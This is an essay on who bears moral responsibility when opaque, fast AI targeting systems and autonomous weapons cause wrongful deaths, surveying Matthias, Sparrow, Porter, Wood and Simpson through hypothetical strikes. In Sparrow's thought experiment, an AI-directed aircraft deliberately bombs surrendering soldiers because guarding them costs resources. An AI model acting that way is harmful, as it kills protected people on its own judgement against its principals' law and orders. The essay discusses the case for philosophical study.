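# Responsibility for military decisions made with opaque and fast AI systems

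## How learning systems enter military decisions, and what responsibility requires

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find and rank targets and to suggest how to attack them, and some weapons can select and strike a target with no further human action. Much of this software consists of learning systems, which are programs whose behaviour comes from patterns fitted to data rather than rules written by a programmer. People often cannot explain how these systems produced a particular output, and the output may arrive faster than anyone can check it. This opacity and speed complicate the question of who is responsible for a wrongful death or a failed defence, and philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether either one changes who should bear the blame.

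The practice is already widespread. In January 2026 about 50,000 people used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that merges intelligence feeds and speeds up American targeting, and by September more than 100,000 did. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who gave these figures. A second official credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, an average of about one every four minutes. Both men were praising their own programme, and the total does not show how much of the work on each target the software did. The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, for which its staff now face near-term deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

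### Learning systems and opacity

Older military software follows rules. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), a study of military decision software that Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the example of a program that works out how far an aircraft can fly. The program applies a formula to the fuel level and speed, and the same inputs always give the same answer. An officer who doubts the answer can read the formula and redo the calculation.

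Nobody can write a comparable formula for recognising a missile launcher in a photograph, across every angle, shadow and camouflage net. Developers therefore build an image classifier from examples. They collect thousands of pictures and have people label each one "launcher" or "not a launcher". Each picture enters the program as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each point. The program multiplies and adds these numbers through successive layers, using adjustable values called weights, and the last layer produces a score between 0 and 1. At first the weights are random and the scores are worthless. The training procedure compares each score with the human label, computes an error, and works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to it. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error, so that a weight *w* becomes *w* −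 *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the error and *η* is a small step size. After many rounds, most of the scores agree with the labels, and the developers test the classifier on pictures they held back from training.

A score of 0.85 for a new photograph reflects how closely the picture matches patterns in the labelled examples. An officer can take it to mean that 85 in 100 objects with that score are launchers only if testers have checked that scores match real frequencies. The score also comes without a reason that the officer could examine, such as "four axles and a raised tube".

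*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that the training method is well understood and that students in a first course often program it themselves. Anyone who has the file of a finished network can also list every weight and repeat every multiplication. But according to *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), people lack a way to interpret that arithmetic in terms of the thing it concerns, so they cannot understand how the parts contribute to the result. Opacity, or the "black box" problem, means that people can see the inputs and outputs but cannot say how one led to the other.

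A system can be opaque to one person and not to another. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, builds on the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all the elements that matter for understanding it. In 2016, Jenna Burrell traced opacity to the secrecy of companies and states, the technical illiteracy of most users, and the scale and complexity of the models. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) restates these three sources.

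In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) follow Burrell in tying opacity to users as well as systems. A system is opaque in practice when someone could understand it but a particular user cannot, because she lacks the training or because no human has time to trace its many connections. Frequent retraining adds to the problem because developers may replace a model before reviewers have finished examining it. A system is opaque in principle when nobody, including its developers, can explain it. Its layers may have no meaning a human can identify, or the program may rewrite itself during use, so that nobody can establish afterwards which code was running. Wood and Rebera judge that virtually every system trained on large datasets is opaque in both ways.

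The difference between opacity in practice and opacity in principle matters considerably for responsibility. Money, training and access can reduce opacity in practice, so where it persists, someone has decided to accept it. When a system is opaque in principle, a force can choose only whether to use it and for what. But the distinction is less firm than the terms suggest. Humphreys called a system "essentially" opaque when a person cannot possibly know the relevant elements, but Zednik notes that he meant a practical impossibility, which depends on limited time, money and computing power. So when a force says that nobody could have known something about a system, the reason may be that nobody paid to find out.

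*Deep opacity and AI* (Müller, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who does not know how an output arose and whether they could find out. In shallow opacity, the affected person does not know, but the institution could find out if it wanted to. In standard opacity, the experts do not know either, and in deep opacity they could not know even with their best efforts. Müller's subject is privacy, and his deep category concerns what future methods might extract from a body of data, so it fits targeting only loosely. Shallow opacity fits targeting rather well, because a defence ministry may have the explanation but withhold it from a bereaved family as classified.

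*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* reports that some philosophers think people can establish a black box's reliability without understanding how it works. A military force can measure how often a classifier errs on a certain kind of picture by testing it on enough of them. But a commander approves strikes one at a time, and Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) stress in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that accuracy statistics do not predict what a system will do in a single case. They also stress that researchers who deliberately attack such systems have provoked mistakes that no human observer would make.

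### Between sensor and strike

Officers often describe military decisions using US Air Force colonel John Boyd's scheme of observe, orient, decide, act. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, find possible uses for AI at every stage. Drones and satellites gather images, and a classifier labels the objects in them. Other software combines these labels with intercepted calls and location data, ranks the possible targets, proposes a weapon and estimates the harm to civilians. A person then approves the strike, and a crew carries it out. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven Smart System, began in April 2017 with an early step in this chain, sorting drone video from the Middle East. By 2019 the United States had more than four million hours of this video.

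A decision-support system is software that sorts information or recommends targets or actions, but formally leaves the decision to a person. Nadibaidze and colleagues group these systems by whether they describe, predict or prescribe, though many do more than one. Descriptive output might label a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. In an ICRC illustration, prescriptive output gives 85% confidence that the vehicle is an enemy tank and recommends long-range artillery.

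As recommendations grow more complete, people have less to decide. Staff once made a separate judgement at each step, and could catch a colleague's mistake before it reached the next one. Holland Michel warns that a single tool can combine these steps into one output, leaving the human only to approve or reject it. He cites an experiment from the early 2000s in which a planning tool cut a 16-hour process to 20 minutes. Some of the time saved was presumably wasted effort, but some may have been time in which somebody would have objected.

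An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This is a working definition; *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) observes that people in the American debate still disagree about what the term covers. The same classifier can advise a person or control an autonomous weapon, and Wood and Rebera use this to isolate what autonomy adds. Suppose an opaque identification system flags an unarmed man as a threat. If the system only advises, a guard can look at the video, see that the man has no weapon, and do nothing. If the system is built into an autonomous weapon, the same error can kill him, and nobody can call the weapon back when it is out of radio range. Opacity also makes it hard to restrict the weapon in advance to situations it handles well, because its users may not know which situations those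 are.

A person is "in the loop" when each action needs that person's approval, and "on the loop" when he or she can only watch the system and stop it. Decision-support systems are designed to keep a person in the loop, while an autonomous weapon may have a supervisor on the loop or no one at all. Neither position guarantees much control, because the supervisor may be too slow to intervene and the approver may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. These problems have led to calls for meaningful human control, which means that people understand and direct a use of force well enough to answer for it.

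### Where the haste comes from

Amoroso and colleagues argue that some time pressure is inherent in the threat itself. In nuclear early warning, for example, less than 30 minutes typically pass between a missile's launch and its impact. Advocates of AI in early warning hope that faster detection will give leaders more time to think, but Amoroso and colleagues doubt it. Because a rare false alarm could start a nuclear war, officers would have to verify the system's output, which takes longer when the output is opaque. Verification might take up all the time that faster detection saved. Amoroso and colleagues give no timings from any actual system, but their argument identifies what matters as the time left after verification.

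Time pressure is induced when a force chooses the tempo itself, as Israel reportedly did in its targeting in Gaza. Anonymous sources told the magazines +972 and Local Call that automation had raised output "from 50 targets a year to 100 targets a day", and one complained that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. If the sources are right, the pressure to work fast came from headquarters. When a superior sets the deadline, rather than an incoming missile, someone has to justify that choice too.

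### What responsibility requires

*Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, sets out a few conditions that most philosophical accounts agree on for holding a person morally responsible. The person must have been able to affect the outcome (the control condition). She must have known, or should have known, what might happen (the knowledge condition). She must also have been free to act otherwise, which coercion can rule out.

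Computers make the control condition harder to meet even when they don't learn. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients, three of whom died. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports all contributed, and the investigators found it hard to blame any single person. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. A targeting chain involves at least as many people: image labelers, developers, testers, intelligence analysts, the commander and the crew.

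The knowledge condition depends on what a person "should have known". Müller's example is the South African runner Oscar Pistorius, who shot his girlfriend through a closed door and said he had taken her for a burglar. The courts had to ask what he believed and what he ought to have realised; they convicted him first of culpable homicide and later of murder. Müller also holds that people cannot be responsible for what they cannot know. With a learning system, much depends on what exactly the person could not know. A commander may have no idea why a classifier makes mistakes but still be aware of the risk, because they know that it makes mistakes and roughly how often.

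"Responsible" also has several meanings that everyday speech does not separate. Culpability means that others can rightly blame or punish a person for a harm. Answerability means owing others an explanation of a decision, whether or not one is to blame for it. Liability means owing compensation or repair, sometimes without fault. For example, an employer can owe damages for an accident that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. The ICRC holds that individuals and their commanders are responsible for legal judgements in war and cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine, but it acknowledges that how people interact with these systems may make individual criminal responsibility harder to enforce.

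### A strike on a lorry

Suppose a decision-support system flags a lorry beside a clinic as a mobile missile launcher, with a score of 0.91, and recommends a strike within six minutes, before the lorry can move. The commander looks at the image, makes out a long shape under a tarpaulin, and approves. The lorry was carrying pipes for a well, and the strike kills nine civilians.

The commander was in the loop because nothing happened without her consent. If the same classifier had guided an autonomous weapon, her last decision might have been to launch it, perhaps before the lorry arrived. The network was opaque to her in practice because she could not have read its weights. If even the developers cannot explain why it gave pipes under canvas a score of 0.91, it may be opaque in principle. The pressure of having six minutes would be inherent if a real launcher in that spot could have fired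 on a city, and induced if headquarters had set a quota of strikes for each shift.

She formally met the control condition because she could have refused. Whether she had meaningful control depends on whether six minutes was long enough for checks such as a second pass by a drone. She did not know that the lorry was harmless, so the question about knowledge is whether she should have suspected it. If testers had warned her that the classifier confused pipes with launchers, she seems culpable. If they had found the flaw and told nobody, the blame seems to lie with them. If no reasonable test would have exposed it, perhaps nobody is culpable. Her superiors could be criminally liable under command responsibility, which covers subordinates' crimes that a commander should have prevented or punished, but only if somebody committed a crime.

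Answerability is harder for her to avoid, because she can explain why she relied on the system and what she checked, though she cannot explain why it gave that score. The state might owe the families compensation even if everyone in the chain acted with care.

Should the system's opacity and the haste of the decision shift responsibility from this commander to the people who built the system, bought it or set its pace? Or do they leave nobody responsible, as Andreas Matthias feared in 2004 when he described a "responsibility gap"? It is also unclear when anyone could settle the matter. The families want an answer now, but collecting the test records, the exact version of the software and the commander's own account may take far longer.

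## Philosophical arguments about whether responsibility shifts

Two articles shaped much of the philosophical debate about cases like the strike on the lorry. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can cause harms for which nobody is responsible. In 2007 Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons and concluded that it would be unethical to use them. Many critics reply that somebody is still responsible, usually because somebody chose to use the machine. This reply works well when the problem is opacity but less well when it is speed, especially if a force had good reasons to depend on a fast system.

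### The argument for a gap

Matthias begins *The responsibility gap* with how people divide blame for ordinary machines. An operator who switches on a machine accepts responsibility for the results as long as it does what the manufacturer's manual describes. If it does something else, the manufacturer is at fault. The same rule applies to things that need no manual, such as candles. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. Matthias argues that the manual transfers control to the operator because she learns from it what to expect and can then decide how to act.

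He thinks learning machines break this arrangement. His reasoning fits into five steps:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it. She must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among alternatives.
2. A learning machine forms its own rules of behaviour through training or use, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
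3. People who cannot predict what a machine will do in a particular situation do not have enough control over it.
4. The manufacturer and the operator are therefore not responsible for what it does.
5. Nobody else has more control than they do, so nobody is responsible.

Matthias gives the example of a vehicle on Mars. In one version, a technician steers it from Earth by radio, with a signal delay of 20 minutes, and it falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Matthias says that nobody is responsible for this accident and that society bears the loss. In another version, the vehicle steers itself. It films each stretch of ground it crosses, records how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to judge new ground. If it falls into a hole, the operator can say that she gave no command, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle relied on pictures it took after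 landing. The first version involves no learning, so blameless accidents are not new, but Matthias worries that learning machines will make them common.

The second step is strongest for machines that keep learning while in use. Matthias describes a lift system in an office tower that has to adapt to a week-long conference on the 34th floor. It learns by trial and error, so its method involves some errors that no programmer can remove. The launcher classifier's weights, by contrast, stay fixed after training unless the developers retrain it, so testers can examine the same program that the commander will use. Matthias accepts that people can infer what a trained network does by feeding it test patterns. Even so, nobody can predict an individual output from such a system.

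Matthias also anticipated the problem of speed. He says people cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do, or one that handles too many variables too quickly, such as the control system of a nuclear power plant. He doubts society will give up such machines, so he expects the responsibility gap to widen.

### Programmer, commander and machine

Matthias mentions missile targeting only in passing. Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) imagines an aircraft, directed by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The AI had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, but they do not justify it. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks who should be charged when an AI does it, and he rejects each candidate for a different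 reason.

The programmers would be to blame if they had been negligent. But if they warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets, the buyers took on the risk. Sparrow's more basic objection to blaming the programmers is that a system that learns from its surroundings can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

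One argument for holding the commander responsible is that she knew the risk and sent the machine out anyway, much as an artillery officer accepts that some shells will land off target. Sparrow grants that the comparison may be close enough if "autonomous" only means "not fully predictable". But a shell does not choose its target, and if the machine really does, the commander's orders influence its actions without determining them. Sparrow thinks that at some point it then becomes unfair to blame her.

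The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that we can hold someone responsible only if we could punish them, and that punishment has to involve suffering we would take seriously. Leaving a robot's gears unoiled would not satisfy a victim's family. If engineers built a machine whose suffering mattered, it would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a human would still risk a person's life.

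Sparrow accepts that accidents without a culprit happen in every war. He objects to a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible, because he thinks respect for the dead and their families requires someone to answer for each death. An army could declare the commander responsible, but it would then risk punishing her for something she did not control.

Sparrow's argument depends heavily on the step about the commander, but he gives it little support. He does not explain what "really" choosing involves, and he leaves the sense in which a machine could attack another target "somewhat mysterious". He also says that the autonomous weapons existing in 2007 were still comparable to other long-range weapons that can go astray, so his argument did not excuse the commanders who used them. Wood and Rebera hold that machines only execute processes and do not decide or choose anything. If they are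 right, an officer who launches an autonomous weapon is still in the same position as the artillery officer. Their objection would not affect Matthias's argument, which depends on prediction rather than on whether machines choose.

### Predicting mistakes without predicting each one

A simpler objection to the third step of Matthias's argument is that people can foresee that a system will make mistakes without foreseeing which ones. Suppose testers find that the classifier mistakes 2% of ordinary lorries for missile launchers, and a force then uses it on 500 ordinary lorries. The expected number of false alarms is ten. If the errors are independent, the chance of no false alarms is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 24,000. The commander can be practically certain that the classifier will misidentify some lorries, even though she cannot say which. If she orders a strike on every lorry it flags, she has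 accepted about ten wrongful strikes.

Matthias rejects this reply in a footnote, saying that a statistic about how well most lifts perform is no guarantee against errors and so does not help to settle who is responsible. He is right that it is no guarantee, but people are often responsible for harms they could foresee only as risks. A driver who speeds past a school does not know which child will step into the road, or whether any will, and people do not accept that as an excuse. Matthias comes close to admitting this in another footnote, where he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without advertising their dangers. He calls that "a different point", but it may well be the main one for the families of the people by the clinic.

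An error rate has limits as evidence, though. It applies only where the lorries in the field resemble those in the test, and the errors may not be independent. If every lorry from one depot carries pipes under a tarpaulin, the classifier might misclassify all of them on the same morning. An enemy can also cause errors on purpose. Someone also has to measure the rate and tell the commander. If nobody measured it, she may lack the knowledge that would make her culpable, but someone chose to field the system without that measurement.

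### Tracing a harm to an earlier choice

Philosophers call it tracing when they base a person's responsibility for an outcome on an earlier choice. The usual example is a drunk driver who can no longer control his car when he hits someone. He is responsible because he was sober when he started drinking and knew that he would drive home. With a learning system, the earlier choice might be to switch it on, approve it for a mission, or buy it.

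Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, asks whether a machine would ever act if nobody pressed the start button. He imagines a car factory in which robots do all the work once a person has started them. When production goes as planned, he finds it reasonable to say that this person is responsible for the car. He then supposes that a part is missing and the robots redesign the car to work without it. Calderonio denies that they decided to do so, since they only ran a program that allowed for such changes from the beginning. But he concedes that it may be too much to hold the person fully responsible for a result that she could neither foresee nor control.

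The concession seems right, and it exposes a weakness in the argument. The person who pressed the start button helped cause the outcome, but that doesn't establish how much blame she deserves, and she may know less about the robots than anyone else in the building. Whoever allowed the robots to redesign cars without asking made a choice that bears more directly on the result.

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, develops a version of tracing that can take account of this. She treats using an autonomous system as delegation. A harm traces back both to the people on the ground who hand over the task and to the people further up who design and approve the system for it, even if none of them foresaw the harm. In one of her cases, a missile finds and destroys a terrorist group's munitions factory without killing anyone. The debris blocks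 and contaminates a village's only clean water supply, putting a hundred people in grave danger until help arrives.

Porter argues that the harm in such a case is attributable to everyone who took part in the decision to delegate, so it is appropriate to assess what they did. They are also to blame if they were negligent, or if the purpose of the mission did not justify the risk they imposed on others. The officers who sent the missile would therefore have to explain themselves to the villagers in any case, but would deserve blame only if their reasons for sending it turned out to be inadequate.

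Other philosophers argue that commanders can be responsible for what autonomous weapons do. Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that commanders control whether these weapons inflict harm, and that a superior can be morally responsible because she is in command. She can decide whether to deploy a weapon without foreseeing each of its movements. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also disagrees with Sparrow and locates responsibility in the military chain of command. Sparrow could reply that deciding whether to deploy a weapon is different from deciding whom it kills. That is true, but it is equally true of an officer who sends out a patrol, and armies usually assign her some responsibility for what the patrol does.

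### Signing for the machine in advance

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything that happens in a war. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for whatever the machines end up doing.

This would remove some of the unfairness that troubled Sparrow, because an officer who volunteers has less cause to complain than one whose superiors pick her out after a disaster. It would also give the families an identifiable person to hold answerable. But accepting responsibility cannot make a person culpable. If a man agrees to go to prison for his brother's theft, he still did not steal anything. A general who signs for a fleet of autonomous weapons can take on liability and promise to answer for them, but whether she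 deserves blame depends on what she knew and did before she signed. That promise may also be hard to keep if the system is opaque. And an officer whose career depends on signing may not be doing so voluntarily.

Maximilian Kiener argues in a 2024 article, subtitled "No Gap, but Abundance", that many people are responsible when AI causes harm, and that the difficulty is dealing with so many of them. In the lorry case, those who might be responsible range from the tester who kept quiet about pipes to the headquarters that set the quota. Kiener's view describes badly run programmes well, but it is less convincing where everyone took reasonable care, because many people may each have contributed a little without any of them doing anything wrong.

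### Four gaps

Some of these disagreements arise because the parties mean different things by responsibility. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four kinds of responsibility and argue that AI can create a gap in each. They divide answerability, as the term is used here, into a moral and a public form.

| Gap | What goes missing | In the case of the lorry |
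|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the wrong | Each person involved has a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | The commander cannot tell the families why the lorry scored 0.91 |
| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain their actions to citizens | A contractor holds the test records, and parliament cannot see them |
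| Active responsibility | Awareness of one's duty to prevent harm, and the will to act on it | Engineers improved the accuracy score and never asked what else looks like a launcher |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Matthias and Sparrow "fatalists" and say that they looked only at the first gap. They also deny that learning machines created that gap, since the problem of many hands is much older. AI adds people to the chain and makes it harder for each of them to foresee the result. They expect the gap to give people less reason to take care, because they can count on an excuse, and to make victims less likely to receive compensation. They cite the philosopher John Danaher's warning that an angry public may look for a scapegoat.

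The division helps in judging the replies to Matthias, because most of them fill only some of the gaps. A general who signs a "blank cheque", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the system does, ensures compensation and perhaps an explanation, but this doesn't make anyone culpable. Software that explains its outputs might help the commander talk to the families, if engineers can make it work, but it wouldn't stop a contractor from keeping information secret. The fourth gap seems different, because engineers who ignore a duty to prevent harm still have that duty, and may be culpable if harm results.

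Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, go further and call the idea of a responsibility gap incoherent, preferring to discuss "control gaps". Their proposal usefully directs attention to something a force can fix before anyone dies, though it would not excuse anyone from answering the families of those killed.

### When only a machine is fast enough

Tracing responsibility back to an earlier decision works fairly well for opaque systems, since a person can take her time deciding whether to rely on something she does not understand, but speed removes that time. Sparrow expected that in some kinds of combat, especially air combat, there would be less time to make a decision than a human needs, so only machines could take part.

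In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, Simpson imagines a successor to Phalanx, a warship gun system that shoots down incoming missiles, either with an operator's approval or by itself. The successor has to hit 1,000 drones in five seconds, at a range of no more than 500 metres, and fires only while an operator holds down a button. That allows five milliseconds for each target. The operator is in the loop, but Simpson finds it "highly dubious" that she is responsible for the strikes in a way that would make her liable for mistakes. He says a navy that put her there to have someone to blame would be exploiting her.

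Suppose the system hits a passing rescue helicopter among the drones. The operator might plead necessity, but the word can mean two things. It can mean that firing was the right thing to do, because the ship would otherwise have sunk. That justifies pressing the button, but not killing the helicopter's crew, since their deaths did nothing to save the ship. For those deaths she needs an excuse, which is that nobody could have told the helicopter from a drone in five milliseconds. It is a good excuse for everything that happened within the five seconds. It doesn't cover what she did at human speed. If she left the automatic mode on all afternoon for convenience, or ignored a radio call from the helicopter ten minutes earlier, she can still be at fault. (Whether a court would agree depends on how the law treats intent and command responsibility.)

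There is a strong case that the rest of the responsibility moves to other people. Months before the attack, officials with test results, legal advice and time to think wrote the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may fire and at what. They decided when the ship could use the automatic mode and how it should treat aircraft that do not identify themselves. Other officials decided to rely on this gun instead of escorts or longer-range defences, which would have left more time. All these people had knowledge and control that the operator lacked, and their decisions left her with five milliseconds. People who take away someone's chance to choose can hardly shift the blame to her because her finger was on the button. If blame stayed with her, they would also have little reason to make the system safer. Simpson similarly places responsibility mainly with those who authorise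 a system and regulate its use.

The case is even stronger when the time pressure is induced. It also holds to some extent when the pressure is inherent, because the navy had years to prepare for the drones, even though they leave only five seconds to respond.

Tracing does not automatically favour restraint, because the same reasoning applies to a failed defence. Suppose the rules require a human to approve every shot, and the ship sinks because no one could approve a thousand shots in time. The operator followed her orders. Whoever wrote the rules would have to explain to the sailors' families why caution about helicopters was worth the risk to the ship.

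### When the earlier choice was reasonable

Tracing holds someone responsible for a later harm because of an earlier wrong choice, so it doesn't work when nobody made a mistake earlier on either. Suppose that a ship under attack by a swarm of drones has a 30% chance of being hit without the automatic mode and a 3% chance with it. Tests suggest that the automatic mode will hit an innocent aircraft about once in 10,000 uses. The navy looks for a safer system and finds none. It restricts the mode to attacks by swarms and warns other aircraft to stay away. Then the mode hits an innocent aircraft. If we follow responsibility back from the operator, we reach an admiral who weighed the evidence and decided well. The drunk driver, by contrast, had already done something wrong when he started drinking.

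Porter's distinction gives part of an answer. The helicopter crew's deaths are attributable to the admiral, who has to explain her decision, but she is not to blame if the purpose justified the risk. Simpson also separates responsibility from blame. He holds that an individual or institution is always responsible for a killing by an autonomous weapon, even though there may be nobody to blame for it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* defends the related view that any responsibility gap need not be a problem.

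Simpson sets a demanding standard for what counts as reasonable. The weapon must expose civilians and others who may not be targeted to less risk than a force without such weapons would, and the risk must be as low as the technology allows. A force may not protect its own soldiers by shifting danger onto these people. The admiral might fail this test, because her automatic mode lowers the risk to her sailors but may slightly raise the risk to anyone flying nearby. Critics who say that tracing fails when the earlier choice was reasonable should therefore show that it was reasonable towards the people who died, not only towards the crew.

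A harder version of the objection comes from competition between states. Sparrow predicted that once one country had weapons that could fight without human oversight, all the others would have a powerful incentive to acquire them. Each government might then come to depend on fast machines as a sensible response to its rivals. Tracing would lead back through a series of defensible decisions to an arms race that nobody in particular had chosen. One could still blame governments for failing to agree on limits, but a diplomatic failure ten years earlier is only distantly connected to responsibility for an incident involving one helicopter.

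### Subordinates, children and dogs

Commanders have always depended on people whose reasoning they could not inspect. If a lieutenant mistakes a load of pipes for a missile launcher, his captain cannot inspect the brain processes that produced the mistake. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, points out that humans are fundamentally opaque and that we trust one another anyway. If the lieutenant's hidden reasoning does not remove responsibility, it is hard to see why a machine's should.

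However, the lieutenant, unlike a classifier, is himself responsible, and this difference has little to do with opacity. His superiors can ask him why he fired and check his reasons against what he saw and what his training taught him. People do misremember and invent reasons, but others can hold their errors and dishonesty against them. When the captain has a good excuse, the lieutenant may still be to blame. If a classifier replaces the lieutenant, nobody is in that position. The comparison therefore suggests that an opaque delegate causes no responsibility gap as long as it can answer for what it does.

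This is why Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Children can act on their own, and their commanders don't fully control them, but they are too young to bear responsibility for killing. Wood objects that the comparison brings in all the other wrongs of using children in war. He also thinks it suggests too much unpredictability, since a lawful weapon must be predictable enough for a force to control its effects. The second objection partly fails, because Sparrow says explicitly that child soldiers need not be unreliable. A better reply is that most people readily blame the adults who arm child soldiers. But those adults do wrong by recruiting children at all, so the example does not help us judge a commander whose decision to use a machine was reasonable.

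Wood prefers to compare such systems to dogs. Armies have long used animals that they could train thoroughly but never fully predict. A handler needs to know her particular dog, including the conditions in which it is likely to misbehave, but she doesn't need to know how its brain works. She decides when to take off the muzzle. If the dog bites the wrong person, she is responsible, because planning for such mistakes is a core part of her job. Wood wants the people who use opaque systems to become handlers like this. They would help train the system and try to trick or break it. They could refuse to use it in the field, and they would help find out afterwards what went wrong.

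Wood acknowledges that the comparison with dogs is imperfect. A dog errs out of fear or frenzy, while software may err because of bad training data or deliberate interference. A dog's mistake is usually isolated, but a software mistake often reflects a wider fault, and a network can spread it to many weapons at once. Handlers may also grow too attached. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot.

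The comparison has further difficulties. A handler gets to know a dog over months or years, and the dog stays more or less the same. Developers can replace a model overnight, and what the commander learned about the old one may not apply to the new one. Also, most users of a large system such as Maven had no part in training it, and probably few of them tried to make it fail before they used it. Wood could fairly answer that this is a criticism of how forces introduce such systems. But then his account of who is responsible applies to a force that followed his advice, and it fits less well where a user received the software last week with an order to use it. A commander also has no time to call off a system that acts in five milliseconds, as a handler might call off a dog.

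### Advice that nobody would have thought of

All these comparisons assume that a person with enough experience can tell when the system is going wrong. Simpson argues that people will not be able to do this with the most valuable systems. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to the expert commentators. The program estimated the chance that a human would have played it at 1 in 10,000. The move turned out to be decisive, and AlphaGo won the match by four games to one.

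Simpson expects military decision-support systems to show the same "unpredictable brilliance". A system might recommend sending tanks into a town, where doctrine calls for infantry because tanks are vulnerable in narrow streets. It may have calculated that the enemy has hardly any infantry nearby and that tanks could reach a vital bridge in time, but the commander may not see those calculations. The advice is valuable because she would not have thought of it, but for the same reason her experience would lead her to reject it. She can judge it only by the system's general reliability, which other people established. Simpson concludes that if she uses the system as instructed, she is not to blame when the plan fails, and responsibility passes to the institutions that approved the system. He extends this to unsurprising recommendations and adds that she would deserve no praise for successes.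 He also argues that if her force knows the system does better than its commanders, she has a duty to follow it.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci class an earlier article that Simpson co-wrote as "deflationist", meaning it underestimates how much AI changes. The charge fits this argument less well, since Simpson expects AI to remove most of a commander's present responsibility. But there are other reasons to doubt his conclusion. The person who receives a recommendation cannot tell whether it is brilliant or faulty, so someone has to know how often each occurs. AlphaGo's successor learned from 4.9 million games against itself, with fixed rules and a clear winner each time. War has no equivalent, and Simpson says that exercises cannot reproduce an enemy who adapts. In that case, the institutions that approved the system do not know how reliable it will be in the next war either. They can still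 be responsible for approving it in ignorance, but the commander's duty to obey it has much less basis.

His example also concerns where to send tanks, so if the plan fails, most of the people who die are likely to be soldiers, who accepted some risk when they joined. A surprising recommendation about whom to attack is different. If a system flags a lorry beside a clinic and the commander thinks it looks ordinary, her surprise is evidence of an error. She has seen something that the officials who approved the system never saw, so it would be strange if their general confidence in it relieved her of the need to look again.

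### Judgement in using opaque systems

Wood and Rebera start from the opposite presumption. They say that, other things being equal, a commander should rely on her own judgement, her staff or rule-based software rather than an opaque system, unless the opaque system clearly improves matters. They treat judgement as a resource that tiredness, stress or too many decisions can deplete, and that takes time to recover.

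Their example is a commander who watches a hostile neighbour mobilise. She can handle the present threats, but if the enemy opens a second front she will start to miss things. She has no spare staff, and her rule-based software cannot take on enough of the work. They think she may then hand some tasks to opaque systems, and she has to choose which. She could let them sort the surveillance data, or launch interceptors when certain triggers occur. She could also let them run the whole process of finding and attacking targets, but only when the targets are incoming missiles and drones. Delegating leaves her more attention for the decisions in which a mistake would be hardest to excuse.

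The proposal improves on the start button because it gives a standard for judging whether a decision to delegate is good or bad. A commander who hands over targeting to save herself effort has done something wrong before the system makes any error, so responsibility for a later error can be traced to that earlier fault. Wood and Rebera hold that responsibility may move between people when machines take over their tasks, but never disappears.

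Wood and Rebera discuss two objections to the proposal. The first is that some commanders lack the self-knowledge it demands. They reply that superiors should notice this and take the decision away from those commanders, as they already do with subordinates in distress. The second is that people lose skills they no longer practise. They answer that a commander who delegates only when she must will keep practising, and that if she has delegated anything, she should finish the day with almost no capacity for judgement left. They admit they have no sure remedy if she always delegates the same task first.

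That last rule seems unwise in a war, where the worst surprise may come in the evening. An exhausted commander may also misjudge how exhausted she is. But the main difficulty is how anyone acquires good judgement about an opaque system. People develop reliable intuitions when they find out quickly whether they were right, as a dog handler does, or a pilot who senses that something is wrong with the engine. A commander who orders strikes on distant lorries may never learn what was inside them, and each strike that brings no complaint can make her a little more confident in the system.

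## What the law of war says about fault

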